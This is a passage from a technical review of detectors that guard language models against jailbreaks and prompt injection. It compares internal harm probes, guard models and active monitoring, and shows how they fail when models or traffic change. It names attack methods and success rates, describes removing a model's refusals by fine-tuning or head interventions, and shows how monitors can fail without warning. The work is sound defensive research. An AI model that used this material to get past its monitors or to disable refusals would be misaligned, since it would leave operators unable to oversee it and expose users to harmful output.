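All five internal scores show the reversal. Four of them depend on attention to the start of the prompt, which could fall just because a wrapper makes the prompt longer and spreads attention more thinly. The system prompt's share of attention fell from 0.383 to 0.225. But the reversal remained after the researchers corrected for this, and the fifth score, the refusal-word score, doesn't use attention weights.

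The pattern varied between models. A score built from Qwen's attention had an outcome AUROC of 0.078 on Qwen, far below chance, although only ten attacks succeeded there. Mistral's score had an outcome AUROC of 0.470 on Mistral itself, close to chance. Mistral gave harmful answers to 68 of the 100 plain harmful requests, so there were few refusals for its score to track.

Earlier work on activations found something similar. In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024), successful attacks moved the activations of harmful prompts further towards those of harmless ones than failed attacks did, clearly in the Llama models and less consistently in Gemma-7b. However, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that poems and prompts that buried the request among distractions reduced the harm signal most but didn't have the highest success rates. It suggests that a jailbreak might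 also work by strengthening the model's tendency to be helpful, even while the prompt still registers as harmful. The study compared types of jailbreak, whereas Luo and colleagues mainly compared individual prompts, so both findings can be true. A low harm signal may make an attack more likely to work without being necessary or sufficient.

### What a filter based on the score would block

To see the reversal's practical effect, Luo and colleagues used safe BeaverTails prompts to set a blocking threshold, then applied it to the 100 wrapped harmful requests.

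| False-positive rate, target (measured) | Failed attacks blocked | Successful attacks blocked | Harmful answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 of 73 | 0 of 27 | 27 |
| 5% (5.7%) | 31 of 73 (42.5%) | 4 of 27 (14.8%) | 23 |
| 10% (11.1%) | 59 of 73 (80.8%) | 8 of 27 (29.6%) | 19 |

At the 5% target, the filter blocked 35 of the 100 attacks, but the number of harmful answers fell by only 15%. At a 1% target, it blocked nothing.

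The filter is still better than no filter. It stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have stopped while blocking the same share of safe prompts. Luo and colleagues attribute 53% of the successful attacks that the filter missed at the 5% target to requests it would have missed even without a wrapper, 23% to the general drop in scores caused by wrapping, and 24%, or about five attacks, to the reversed ranking. At the 10% target, the reversal's share rises to 53%.

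Blocking failed attacks can also be useful. An operator may want to know who is trying to jailbreak the model, and a failed attempt may be an early step towards a successful one. Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request until one works, raised the success rate on Llama from 10% to 94%, as labelled by Llama Guard. A detector that spotted the early failures could help the operator suspend the account before an attempt succeeds. This is a good reason to log attempts, but it doesn't justify using the share of attempts caught as an estimate of harm prevented.

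### Llama Guard on the same prompts

Llama Guard would have blocked all 27 successful attacks, even though its outcome AUROC was only 0.507. The figures in the first table and the average effects that Luo and colleagues report are consistent with Llama Guard giving yes-or-no verdicts and flagging 99 of the 100 wrapped harmful requests. The one it missed was an attack that failed. Because it gave nearly all the requests the same verdict, it couldn't rank successes above failures.

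Llama Guard's catches came with many false alarms. The same calculation implies that it flagged 23 of the 100 plain harmless requests and 31 of the wrapped ones. The internal filter's 5.7% false-positive rate comes from different and possibly easier prompts, so the two detectors' catches aren't directly comparable. Llama Guard's result still shows that an external classifier can catch attacks that the protected model and its internal score both miss, if the operator accepts enough false alarms.

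WildJailbreak, a more varied collection of jailbreaks, gives a more informative comparison of rankings. On 350 of its prompts, 133 of which succeeded against Llama, the main internal score had an outcome AUROC of 0.359, compared with 0.625 for Llama Guard. Llama Guard therefore tended to score successful attacks higher than failed ones, as one would hope from a detector that doesn't fail on the same attacks as the model.

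However, Llama Guard also supplied the audit's main success labels. It normally classifies an answer together with its prompt, so a prompt it classifies as harmful may make it more likely to label the answer harmful, which would raise its outcome AUROC. This hardly matters in the matched experiment. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, counted 14 successes on Llama, all among the 27 that Llama Guard counted. Llama Guard had flagged all 14, so its outcome AUROC would still be about 0.506 with Qwen3's labels. The internal score's outcome AUROC stayed at 0.220. But Luo and colleagues report no Qwen3 labels for WildJailbreak, so the 0.625 there deserves less confidence than the reversal does.

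### Training on success instead of harm

The internal features contain information about attack success that a harm score doesn't use. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same attention features to predict which attacks would succeed. On wrapped requests that it hadn't seen in training, its AUROC for predicting success was 0.930. When it blocked as many of these requests as the harm filter had at the 5% target, 6.2% of the remaining requests drew a harmful answer, compared with 35.4% of those the harm filter let through.

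The classifier could simply have learned which wrappers work best. A baseline that knew each wrapper's success rate did fairly well, but its AUROC was 0.156 lower than the classifier's. When the researchers held out each wrapper in turn, the classifier still reached 0.875. On WildJailbreak it reached 0.725, only modestly better than the 0.651 of a classifier that used the prompt's words. With Qwen3's labels, the first classifier's main result fell to 0.883, and those labels contained too few successes to show whether it had learned more than the wrappers' success rates.

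Other evidence suggests that this approach doesn't transfer well to unfamiliar kinds of attack. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the activations at the prompt's last token. On new prompts from the same methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and at least 70% accurate for two others.

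Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of training each time. Accuracy on the missing method was often worse than guessing, and the averages were typically below 70%. The exception was Ministral-8B, which they describe as having no explicit safety training. The probes had still found something that affects the outcome, since shifting the model's activations in the direction that a non-linear probe associated with success nearly doubled the success rate of harmful requests. Different attacks seem to work through different features, so a probe trained on one attack may be poor at predicting whether another will succeed.

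That is compatible with the 0.875 from the matched experiment, where all five wrappers were short English templates placed around the same requests. The 35 methods included misspelled text and long series of examples, which have much less in common.

Researchers have tried a similar split for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model has to process. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained one probe to detect whether an injection is present and another to predict whether the model will obey it. Both use the share of attention that each head gives to the developer's instructions rather than to the data:

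$$\rho_{\ell,h} = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon}$$

$S_{\text{ins}}$ and $S_{\text{data}}$ are the total attention weights on the two parts of the prompt, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The system blocks the prompt only if both probes give a positive result.

The case for ignoring failed attacks is stronger for prompt injections than for jailbreaks. A user may have asked for a summary of a web page that happens to contain an injection. If the model would have ignored the injection, blocking the prompt deprives the user of a legitimate summary. If the model would have refused a jailbreak anyway, the user loses almost nothing when it is blocked. A jailbreak detector that ignored attacks it expected to fail would therefore gain little, and it would let successful attacks through whenever its prediction was wrong.

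### Testing whether the model complies

A detector can look at what the model does instead of predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) developed such a method, called active monitoring, in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. It starts after the model has produced an answer, though an operator could hold the answer back until the check is finished.

The method first sends the answer to OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier for harmful text, and stops if the service finds nothing harmful. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini separates the prompt into the harmful request and the surrounding jailbreak, and replaces the request with a placeholder. The method then fills the placeholder with ten other harmful requests, one at a time, and sends the resulting prompts to Mistral-7B. Each request asks for a different type of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The method flags the original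 prompt if the ten answers contain at least five different types of harm.

Counting types of harm rather than harmful answers avoids giving a high score to a prompt when the model ignores the inserted request. For example, a long role-play prompt might lead the model to continue the original story instead. All ten answers could then be harmful, but they would usually contain the same type of harm, so the prompt would score only 1.

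Piet and colleagues compared active monitoring with an internal filter on about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from 2023. At a 1% false-positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. The internal filter caught a larger share of the failed jailbreaks than of the successful ones.

The 95.9% figure makes the method look better than it is, because the method first checks for a harmful answer, and a jailbreak only counts as successful if it produces one. The figure therefore mainly measures the later steps. Active monitoring did less well on types of attack that weren't in the dataset, catching 79% of successful GCG attacks and 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks. GPT-4o-mini often couldn't separate the request from the jailbreak when part of the prompt was gibberish.

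Active monitoring still did far better on these attacks than a classifier that reads only the prompt. Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to detect jailbreaks and retrained it every week on its own labels. It caught 99.8% of jailbreak attempts in the 2023 data at a 1% false-positive rate, but only 14% of the successful GCG attacks and 10% of the successful AutoDAN ones. The two methods also made partly different mistakes on the 2023 data. Of the jailbreaks that the classifier missed, 57% had drawn a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those. Using both methods raised detection of successful jailbreaks to 99.97%, with a false-positive rate of 1.1%.

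Active monitoring relies on the moderation service to recognise harm, so the protected model doesn't have to. However, it can detect a jailbreak only if the jailbreak also works on Mistral-7B and with other requests. It would therefore probably miss an attack that exploits a quirk of the protected model, and it misses many jailbreaks written for a single request. It also requires generating up to ten extra answers for each suspicious prompt. Piet and colleagues suggest using it mainly to alert analysts to new attacks.

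### How far to trust the labels of success

All of these results depend on software that judges whether an answer was harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six such judges with human labels on two sets of answers. Llama Guard wasn't among them. The best judge, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer deals with each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. HarmBench's classifier, which Kirch and colleagues used, matched them on 88.3% of the first.

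When few attacks succeed, a judge can agree with human labels on most answers and still be wrong about many of the answers it labels successful. In the second set, people labelled 73 of 330 answers as successful. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with them 85.5% of the time, but 35% of the answers it labelled successful were failures according to the human labels.

Luo and colleagues had no human labels, and their judges often disagreed. Llama Guard and Qwen3 agreed on 87% of the wrapped harmful requests for Llama but only 66% for Mistral. A third judge paired a published scoring guide, StrongREJECT, with a model that its designers hadn't intended for the purpose. It counted about 30% of outright refusals as successful attacks, so the researchers left it out of their conclusions. Mu used the same guide with a different model and got 89.5% agreement with people, so the problem was probably the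 model.

The disagreements were even larger for stronger attacks. This table gives the results of seven attacks on Llama, with Llama Guard's labels first and Qwen3's second. AutoDAN-Turbo builds up a library of strategies, and Many-shot fills the prompt with examples of a model complying.

| Attack | Success rate | Outcome AUROC of the internal score |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 17% / 9% | 0.19 / 0.26 |
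| AutoDAN | 34% / 20% | 0.20 / 0.24 |
| TAP | 16% / 6% | 0.31 / 0.21 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 38% / 14% | 0.28 / 0.51 |
| Best-of-N | 94% / 26% | 0.35 / 0.54 |
| PAIR | 52% / 7% | 0.48 / 0.43 |
| Many-shot | 18% / 18% | 0.48 / 0.49 |

Llama Guard guided several of the searches, so some attacks may have found answers that it wrongly classifies as harmful. That could explain why Llama Guard classified 52% of PAIR attacks as successful, while Qwen3 classified only 7% as successful.

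The reversal is clear for GCG and AutoDAN under both judges. For PAIR and Many-shot, the score performs about as well as guessing, and for Best-of-N and AutoDAN-Turbo, the result depends on the judge. None of the 14 values is reliably above 0.5, but the attacks draw on the same pool of 200 requests, so the values aren't independent evidence.

Random labelling errors can't explain the reversal, since they would pull the outcome AUROC towards 0.5. A systematic error could explain it, for example if the low-scoring requests are mild and the model gives fairly innocent answers that a judge wrongly labels as harmful. Qwen3's instructions make this less likely, because they count only substantive and actionable help as success, and the result for the wrapped requests didn't change. It would still be worth having people read the 27 answers, because with so few successes, a handful of wrong labels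 could change the size of the effect considerably.

### Why Latent Guard seemed to do better

Latent Guard flagged most of the plain harmful requests that its three models had answered and nearly all of the successful GCG attacks. The test of a filter that blocks 15% of successful attacks measured something different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The harmful prompts in Zhao and colleagues' main test were all ones the model had failed to refuse. The test included no failed attacks, so it can't show whether Latent Guard scores successful attacks higher than failed ones. A detector that flags 90% of successful attacks and 99% of failed ones has a high detection rate but can still have an outcome AUROC below 0.5.

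The thresholds also differ. Luo and colleagues chose theirs to limit false alarms, while Zhao and colleagues used zero for every model, which flagged most of the safe ToxicChat messages on Llama 2. A looser threshold would have caught more successful jailbreaks in the matched experiment too, as the results at 10% show.

Where the scores are measured may explain some of the rest. The attention scores come from the last token of the whole prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly reflect refusal, so these scores may follow refusal closely even if their training labels describe harm. Latent Guard uses activations from a few tokens earlier and may keep a signal that the attention scores lose. However, it did worse on persuasion attacks, which sometimes made the harm signal itself negative. This suggests that measuring earlier wouldn't solve the problem for every attack.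 Running Latent Guard on the matched prompts, including those that failed, would show how much measuring earlier helps.

### Harm scores on unfamiliar prompts

Luo and colleagues also computed their main score from every attention head, this time testing whether it still separated harmful from harmless prompts when the text changed. Its AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.858 on paraphrases, 0.850 on WildJailbreak, 0.802 on Chinese translations and 0.778 on French ones. It was 0.228 on Japanese translations, which they attribute to a translation program that made all the prompts sound alike.

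Thresholds transferred worse than rankings did. With a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives, the detector caught 3% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts. It would have caught 25% with a threshold chosen for WildJailbreak, so the score could still identify harmful prompts that the original threshold missed.

When the researchers encoded both harmful and harmless prompts in Base64 or a simple letter cipher, the score could barely tell them apart, if at all (AUROC 0.50 to 0.52). When they encoded only the harmful prompts, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, because the score could respond to the encoding itself. A measure of how evenly a prompt uses different characters, which needs no language model, reached at least 0.997 on that easier test.

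## What happens to each kind of detector when the model or its traffic changes?

Luo and colleagues' tests changed the prompts but kept the model fixed. In practice the model changes too, because developers update it, customers fine-tune it, and some people deliberately remove its refusals. Any of these changes can affect a detector that reads the protected model. An external classifier still gives the same verdict on the same input, but changes in traffic can make it less accurate.

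### Weaker safety training

Fine-tuning on a small number of examples can undo a model's safety training. To test whether it also changes the harm signal, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the refusal direction from a model's activations so that it would answer harmful requests, then fine-tuned the model on 50 to 400 of these requests and answers. The model began to answer harmful requests that weren't among the examples. Its harm scores for those requests hardly changed, regardless of the number of examples, so Latent Guard would still have caught them.

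The fine-tuned model also kept traces of refusal. The researchers used activations at the last formatting token to compute the direction from harmless prompts to the harmful ones that the model now answered. Adding this direction to the activations of harmless prompts still caused refusals, though the effect weakened slightly with more fine-tuning examples. A detector based on the refusal direction might therefore keep working after the model stops refusing. The test doesn't show this directly, because the researchers computed a new direction after fine-tuning and did not check the original direction with its original threshold.

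A likely explanation is that fine-tuning a model to comply only has to break the link between recognising harm and refusing. Nothing in the training rewards the model for losing the distinction between a bomb recipe and a bread recipe. That link can depend on a small part of the model. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), intervening on only eight attention heads raised the success rate of attacks on Llama-3 from 0% to over 95%.

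Song, Xie and Yin (2026) argue in *AISA* that models learn to recognise harm before any safety training. They tested an "uncensored" Llama-3.1-8B that others had fine-tuned for maximum helpfulness, without safety constraints. More than 45% of its answers to plain harmful requests were still refusals or only slightly helpful. They train a linear probe on each attention head's output at the prompt's last token, and their detector averages the probabilities from the 16 most accurate heads. They report that it is similarly accurate on ordinary, uncensored and safety-tuned models, and on a "dark" model that others had fine-tuned on forbidden material.

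Including extra heads reduced the detector's accuracy more on the uncensored models, so choosing the right heads mattered more for them. Weak safety training may therefore leave the signal in fewer heads, even if it doesn't remove it.

The researchers trained new probes for every variant, so these results don't show that an existing probe keeps working after the model is fine-tuned. They also compared the weights of probes from different variants. The cosine similarity between two random lists of 128 numbers has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{128} = 0.088$, so a value above three standard deviations, or 0.265, is unlikely to be chance. Many pairs of probes exceeded that value, which is good evidence of a shared signal. But exceeding it isn't enough to justify reusing a probe on another variant, because two probes with a cosine similarity of 0.3 can give the same prompt very different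 scores.

Song and colleagues also tested whether attacks made for one model evade probes on another. The table gives accuracy on a mixture of attacks and harmless prompts.

| Model that the probes read | Attacks made for Mistral-7B | Attacks made for Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 91.2% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% | 97.6% |

The Mistral and Llama-2 probes did better on attacks made for their own model, so optimising an attack against a model's refusals didn't hide it from probes on that model. However, the probes were trained on the same nine types of attack, and the result might differ for an unfamiliar type.

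An operator can also avoid the problem by having the detector read an intact copy of the model. In a small 2026 experiment on Falcon3-1B-Instruct, removing the refusal direction raised the number of harmful prompts the model answered from 2 to 94 out of 100. A detector then blocked 99 of the 100 by checking 36 activation values and getting a model's written verdict on suspicious prompts. Both steps ran on a separate copy that still had its refusal direction, so the result doesn't show that the signal survives in the altered model. Kadali and Papalexakis provide better evidence on that point, since their classifier read the altered Llama 3.1 itself.

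Detectors that need the model to resist a request are much more exposed to changes in the model. SmoothLLM and Gradient Cuff would flag almost nothing on a model that no longer refuses. Fine-tuning on compliant answers also reduces the resistance that GradSafe measures. Song and colleagues' tests on the dark model suggest that asking the model for its own judgement has the same weakness. They rated answers to HarmBench requests from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more harmful help. The average was 2.43 with no defence and 1.88 with SAGE, which prompts the model to consider whether a request is malicious. It fell to 1.05 when they used their probes' score to push the model's output towards a stock refusal.

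### An updated or replaced model

A probe's weights and threshold fit one version of the model. If an update changes a prompt's activation from $h$ to $h + \delta$, the score of an old linear probe changes as follows:

$$s' = w \cdot (h + \delta) + b = s + w \cdot \delta$$

Suppose harmful prompts score about 2, harmless ones score about −2, and the probe blocks anything above 0. If the update lowers every score by 3, harmful prompts score about −1 and harmless ones about −5. The AUROC is unchanged, but the probe no longer blocks anything. Moving the threshold to −3 restores the original blocking. If the update instead changes each score by a different, unpredictable amount, harmful prompts no longer reliably score above harmless ones, and the operator has to refit the probe.

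*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested how well four kinds of monitor survived 12 kinds of update on two models. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, usually did little damage. Fine-tuning often did a lot, whether the new weights were merged into the model or kept in a separate add-on. Some monitors were seven times as fragile as others, and those for private information were the most fragile. An operator therefore can't assume that because one monitor survived an update, the others did too.

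*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3 model against a probe that read its answers. When the probe stayed fixed, the activations crossed its decision boundary within the first few training steps. A probe refitted after every update could still detect harm. The result shows that a fixed probe can fail even when the activations still contain the information it needs. Ordinary updates should do less damage because they don't train against the detector.

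The detector's scores may also give the operator no warning. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's last-token activations, rescaled to length 1. They simulated model updates by adding random noise to those activations. AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8.

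Confidence stays high because it depends on how far a score is from the boundary, not on whether the score is on the correct side. At a score of 3, the classifier labels a comment toxic with 95% confidence. If noise lowers the score to −3, the classifier labels the same comment safe with 95% confidence.

The study gives much weaker evidence about how much damage a real update does. Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise as 2% of the activation's length, or a turn of about 1 degree. But their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, so the noise has a length of about $0.02\sqrt{896} = 0.6$ and turns the activation by about 31 degrees. They also report near-chance performance when every activation moves in the same direction, although that should leave the ranking almost unchanged. They acknowledge that the noise may not resemble real updates and that the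 size of real changes is unknown.

They also conclude that instruction tuning makes toxic and safe text about 20% harder to separate. The comparison can't establish this, because the base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned one had 4 billion.

Refitting might not always be necessary. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its position relative to a set of anchor examples instead of by its raw numbers. If an update rotated all the activations together, their positions relative to the anchors would stay the same. An update that moved harmful prompts closer to harmless ones would still make the two harder for the detector to tell apart.

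A guard model gives the same verdicts after the model it protects is updated, but those verdicts may offer less protection. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Vicuna answered about three times as many web jailbreaks as Llama-3 did, among those that Llama Guard missed. An operator who switched from Llama-3 to Vicuna would see no change in the guard's miss rate. A more capable model could cause a similar problem if it can read a cipher that the guard can't.

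### Different harmless traffic

Changes in traffic affect both internal and external detectors. Developers often set a detector's threshold using tidy, purpose-written instructions, which look different from real users' prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to block 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a collection of such instructions, then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. The table gives the percentage blocked.

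| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

The perplexity filter exceeded its false-positive budget on all four models, so the problem isn't limited to detectors that measure harm or refusal. The Dolly thresholds came from only 200 prompts, and the researchers calculate that chance alone could raise the false-positive rate to about 9%, but most of the rates were higher than that. MTK also had a lower false-positive rate when its thresholds came from 200 ToxicChat prompts, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. MTK and the linear probe had used other Dolly prompts as harmless examples, which gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores and partly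 explains these two detectors' results. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar gap with their middle-layer probe, which blocked 1.8% of the prompts used to set its threshold but 26% of harmless prompts from a benchmark.

Resetting the threshold on real traffic fixes most of the false alarms, but the detector then misses more attacks. On Llama-2, MTK's average detection rate over 12 attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The perplexity filter's rate on Vicuna fell from 22.6% to 12.1%. Small changes in the threshold can also greatly change the detection rate for one type of attack. MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks on Llama-2 when it blocked 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% of those attacks when it blocked 7.6% of harmless prompts.

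### Different reference examples

MTK's scores also depend on its bank of harmful and harmless reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed only this bank, detection of SAA attacks on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. This variation raises some doubt about the original results. Among about 50 random configurations for each model, the published one had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth, and the researchers don't speculate about why.

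To test whether particular examples caused these differences, the researchers replaced 200 of the bank's 800 harmful prompts with prompts shaped like SAA attacks. The new prompts didn't overlap with the test prompts. They then refitted the detector and reset its 5% threshold.

| Model | SAA attacks caught, before and after | Other attacks caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0%, 70.6% | 61.0%, 56.4% |
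| Llama-3 | 0.2%, 100% | 78.5%, 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8%, 32.4% | 47.2%, 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1%, 100% | 56.3%, 49.2% |

Replacing the same prompts with ordinary harmful ones didn't improve SAA detection on any model, so the gains came from the SAA-shaped examples. But adding examples of an attack that the detector misses can make the detector worse at catching other attacks, and on Mistral it also made SAA detection worse.

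Simpler detectors may be easier to repair. Zhao and colleagues repaired Latent Guard by adding a few examples to its harmful centre, but they report the repaired version's results only for harmful examples, so it may also have blocked more harmless ones.

### Attacks from a new source

Most probe developers test on prompts from the same datasets they trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets totalling about 105,000 prompts, which included jailbreaks, harmful requests, prompt injections and harmless text. He compared the usual test with one in which he trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out.

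| Model | AUROC, familiar datasets | AUROC, unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

One reason may be that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. A probe that recognises a prompt as coming from a collection of office emails can classify it correctly without learning anything about attacks. Fomin found that a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations 89.1% of the time. Removing the directions that best predicted the dataset made the probe slightly worse on unfamiliar data, which suggests that some of those directions also carry information about harm. Six other standard remedies didn't close the gap either.

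Results varied widely around the average. With a fixed threshold, the Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of Dolly prompts but 17.4% of Enron emails, having trained on neither dataset. It caught 98.9% of attacks in InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections for AI agents, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Whether an internal detector works on a new kind of attack can therefore depend on which model it protects.

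External detectors also performed unevenly. This table compares the Llama probe, which was always tested on unfamiliar datasets, with two guards and with Llama-3.1-8B, which was asked to judge the prompt.

| Prompts flagged | Probe, strict threshold | Llama Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 64.7% | 97.4% | 36.7% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 59.5% | 28.9% | 48.5% | 60.0% |
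| Indirect prompt injections | 53.1% | 27.4% | 37.3% | 7.1% |
| Harmless prompts | 3.7% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 4.4% |

The probe did better than Llama Guard on jailbreaks, with a similar false-positive rate, but much worse on plain harmful requests. The comparison doesn't show how much worse the guards do on unfamiliar data, because they were already trained, possibly on some of these datasets.

The judge's detection rate for indirect injections also varied from 11% to 93% across four wordings of its instructions. The wording with the highest rate told the judge to act as a security analyst, and with that wording the judge also flagged 91.1% of harmless emails in one dataset. A model used as a judge therefore needs retesting whenever someone edits its instructions, even if its weights stay the same.

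### Maintenance and unnoticed failures

The designs need different checks after a change, and each can fail without an obvious sign.

| Design | After a model update | After a change in traffic | Failure that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, Gradient Cuff | Check that the model still refuses plain harmful requests | Measure false alarms again | The model stops refusing, so the detector stops flagging |
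| Probe or harm score | Test it, then refit it or reset its threshold | Reset the threshold and add new examples | Harmful prompts fall below the old threshold with high confidence |
| MTK | Recompute the activations of all 1,600 references and refit | Reset the threshold and test each type of attack | A new set of references loses an attack that the old one caught |
| Guard model or encoder | Test it together with the new model | Reset the threshold, retrain it or revise its policy | The new model answers more of the prompts that the guard misses |
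| Perplexity filter | Nothing, if it uses a separate model | Reset the threshold | Attackers switch to fluent prompts |

As a compromise, Fomin suggests that operators who can't access the protected model's internals run a small open-weight model beside it and put the probe on that. The probe then keeps working when the protected model is updated, but it no longer directly measures how that model interprets the prompt.

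Operators are likely to notice false alarms because users complain about them. Missed attacks are harder to spot, even if the operator tracks the share of prompts the detector blocks. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the detector blocks 5% of harmless prompts, it blocks about 5.1% of all traffic when it catches every attack and 5.0% when it catches none. Sahoo and colleagues therefore recommend testing on labelled examples at every model update. For an external classifier, that test also has to include the new model's answers, because the classifier's own scores won't change.

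## How often do a detector and the protected model fail on the same prompt?

How often a detector and the protected model fail on the same prompt depends on how often each fails and on whether the detector misses mostly prompts that the model refuses or mostly prompts that it answers. The co-failure correlation, φ (phi), measures how much their failures overlap.

### Calculating the joint failure rate

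Take a set of attack prompts, and let $A$ be 1 for each prompt that the model answers harmfully and 0 for the others. Let $B$ be 1 for each prompt that the detector misses and 0 for each one it blocks. The averages of $A$ and $B$ are the two failure rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $AB$ is 1 only when both fail, so its average is the joint failure rate. The covariance of $A$ and $B$ is the gap between that rate and the one that unrelated failures would give:

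$$\text{cov}(A,B) = P(\text{both fail}) - p_1p_2$$

A list of zeros and ones with average $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and φ is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Rearranging gives the joint failure rate:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose the model answers 30% of attacks harmfully and the detector misses 20% of them. The square root is then about 0.183.

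| φ | Share of attacks on which both fail |
|---|---|
| −0.33 (lowest possible) | 0% |
| −0.2 | 2.3% |
| 0 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% |
| 0.76 (highest possible) | 20% |

φ can't reach 1 in this example because the two failure rates differ. Even at its highest value the detector is worth having, since 30% of attacks would succeed without it and 20% succeed with it. A positive correlation makes a detector less useful than its miss rate suggests, but the detector still helps if it blocks anything that the model would have answered.

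### Joint failures in published counts

Luo and colleagues don't report φ for Llama and the filter built from its internal harm score, but it can be calculated from their counts. Llama gave harmful answers to 27 of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, the filter missed 65 at the 5% target, and both failed on 23. If the failures were unrelated, both would have failed on about 18 requests (0.27 × 0.65 = 0.176).

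$$\varphi = \frac{0.23 - 0.1755}{\sqrt{0.27 \times 0.73 \times 0.65 \times 0.35}} \approx 0.26$$

The filter blocked successful attacks 27.7 percentage points less often than failed ones (95% confidence interval 8.8 to 44.8), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

At the looser 10% target, 33 requests passed the filter and 19 of those got harmful answers, so φ rose to 0.48. Only the threshold changed, not the model or the score. The number of harmful answers fell from 23 to 19, so a higher φ doesn't necessarily mean a worse detector. Part of the rise comes from the maximum possible φ, which increased from 0.45 at the first threshold to 0.87 at the second.

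The counts given earlier for Llama Guard on Wang and colleagues' 1,000 web jailbreaks allow the same calculation for an external classifier.

| Model and detector | Model fails | Detector misses | Both, if unrelated | Both, observed | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, internal filter at 5% | 27% | 65% | 17.6% | 23% | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, internal filter at 10% | 27% | 33% | 8.9% | 19% | 0.48 |
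| Llama-3-8B, Llama Guard | 7.8% | 56.3% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 0.14 |
| Vicuna-13B, Llama Guard | 47.4% | 56.3% | 26.7% | 19.4% | −0.29 |

The two studies used different prompts, so the table can't rank the detectors, but it does show that φ can be negative in practice.

### Why failures coincide

Engineers studied this problem long before jailbreaks, to find out how much safety a backup system adds. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, warn that claims of independence are hard to justify and rarely correct. They apply the theory of joint failures to pairs of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of an attack.

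Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the chance that detector A misses attack $x$, and $\theta_B(x)$ the chance that B misses it. Suppose that for any particular attack, the two detectors fail independently. The chance that both miss the next attack is then an average over all possible attacks:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = \sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x) = Q_AQ_B + \text{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that the next attack is $x$, and $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive when the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Two detectors' failures can therefore be correlated even if neither detector influences the other.

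Suppose half of all attacks are plain requests and half are disguised, and detector A misses 10% of the plain ones and 50% of the disguised ones, or 30% overall. Each possible partner below also misses 30% overall, so if its failures were unrelated to A's, both would miss 9% of attacks.

| Partner for detector A | Misses plain requests | Misses disguised requests | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strengths | 10% | 50% | 13% |
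| Opposite strengths | 50% | 10% | 5% |

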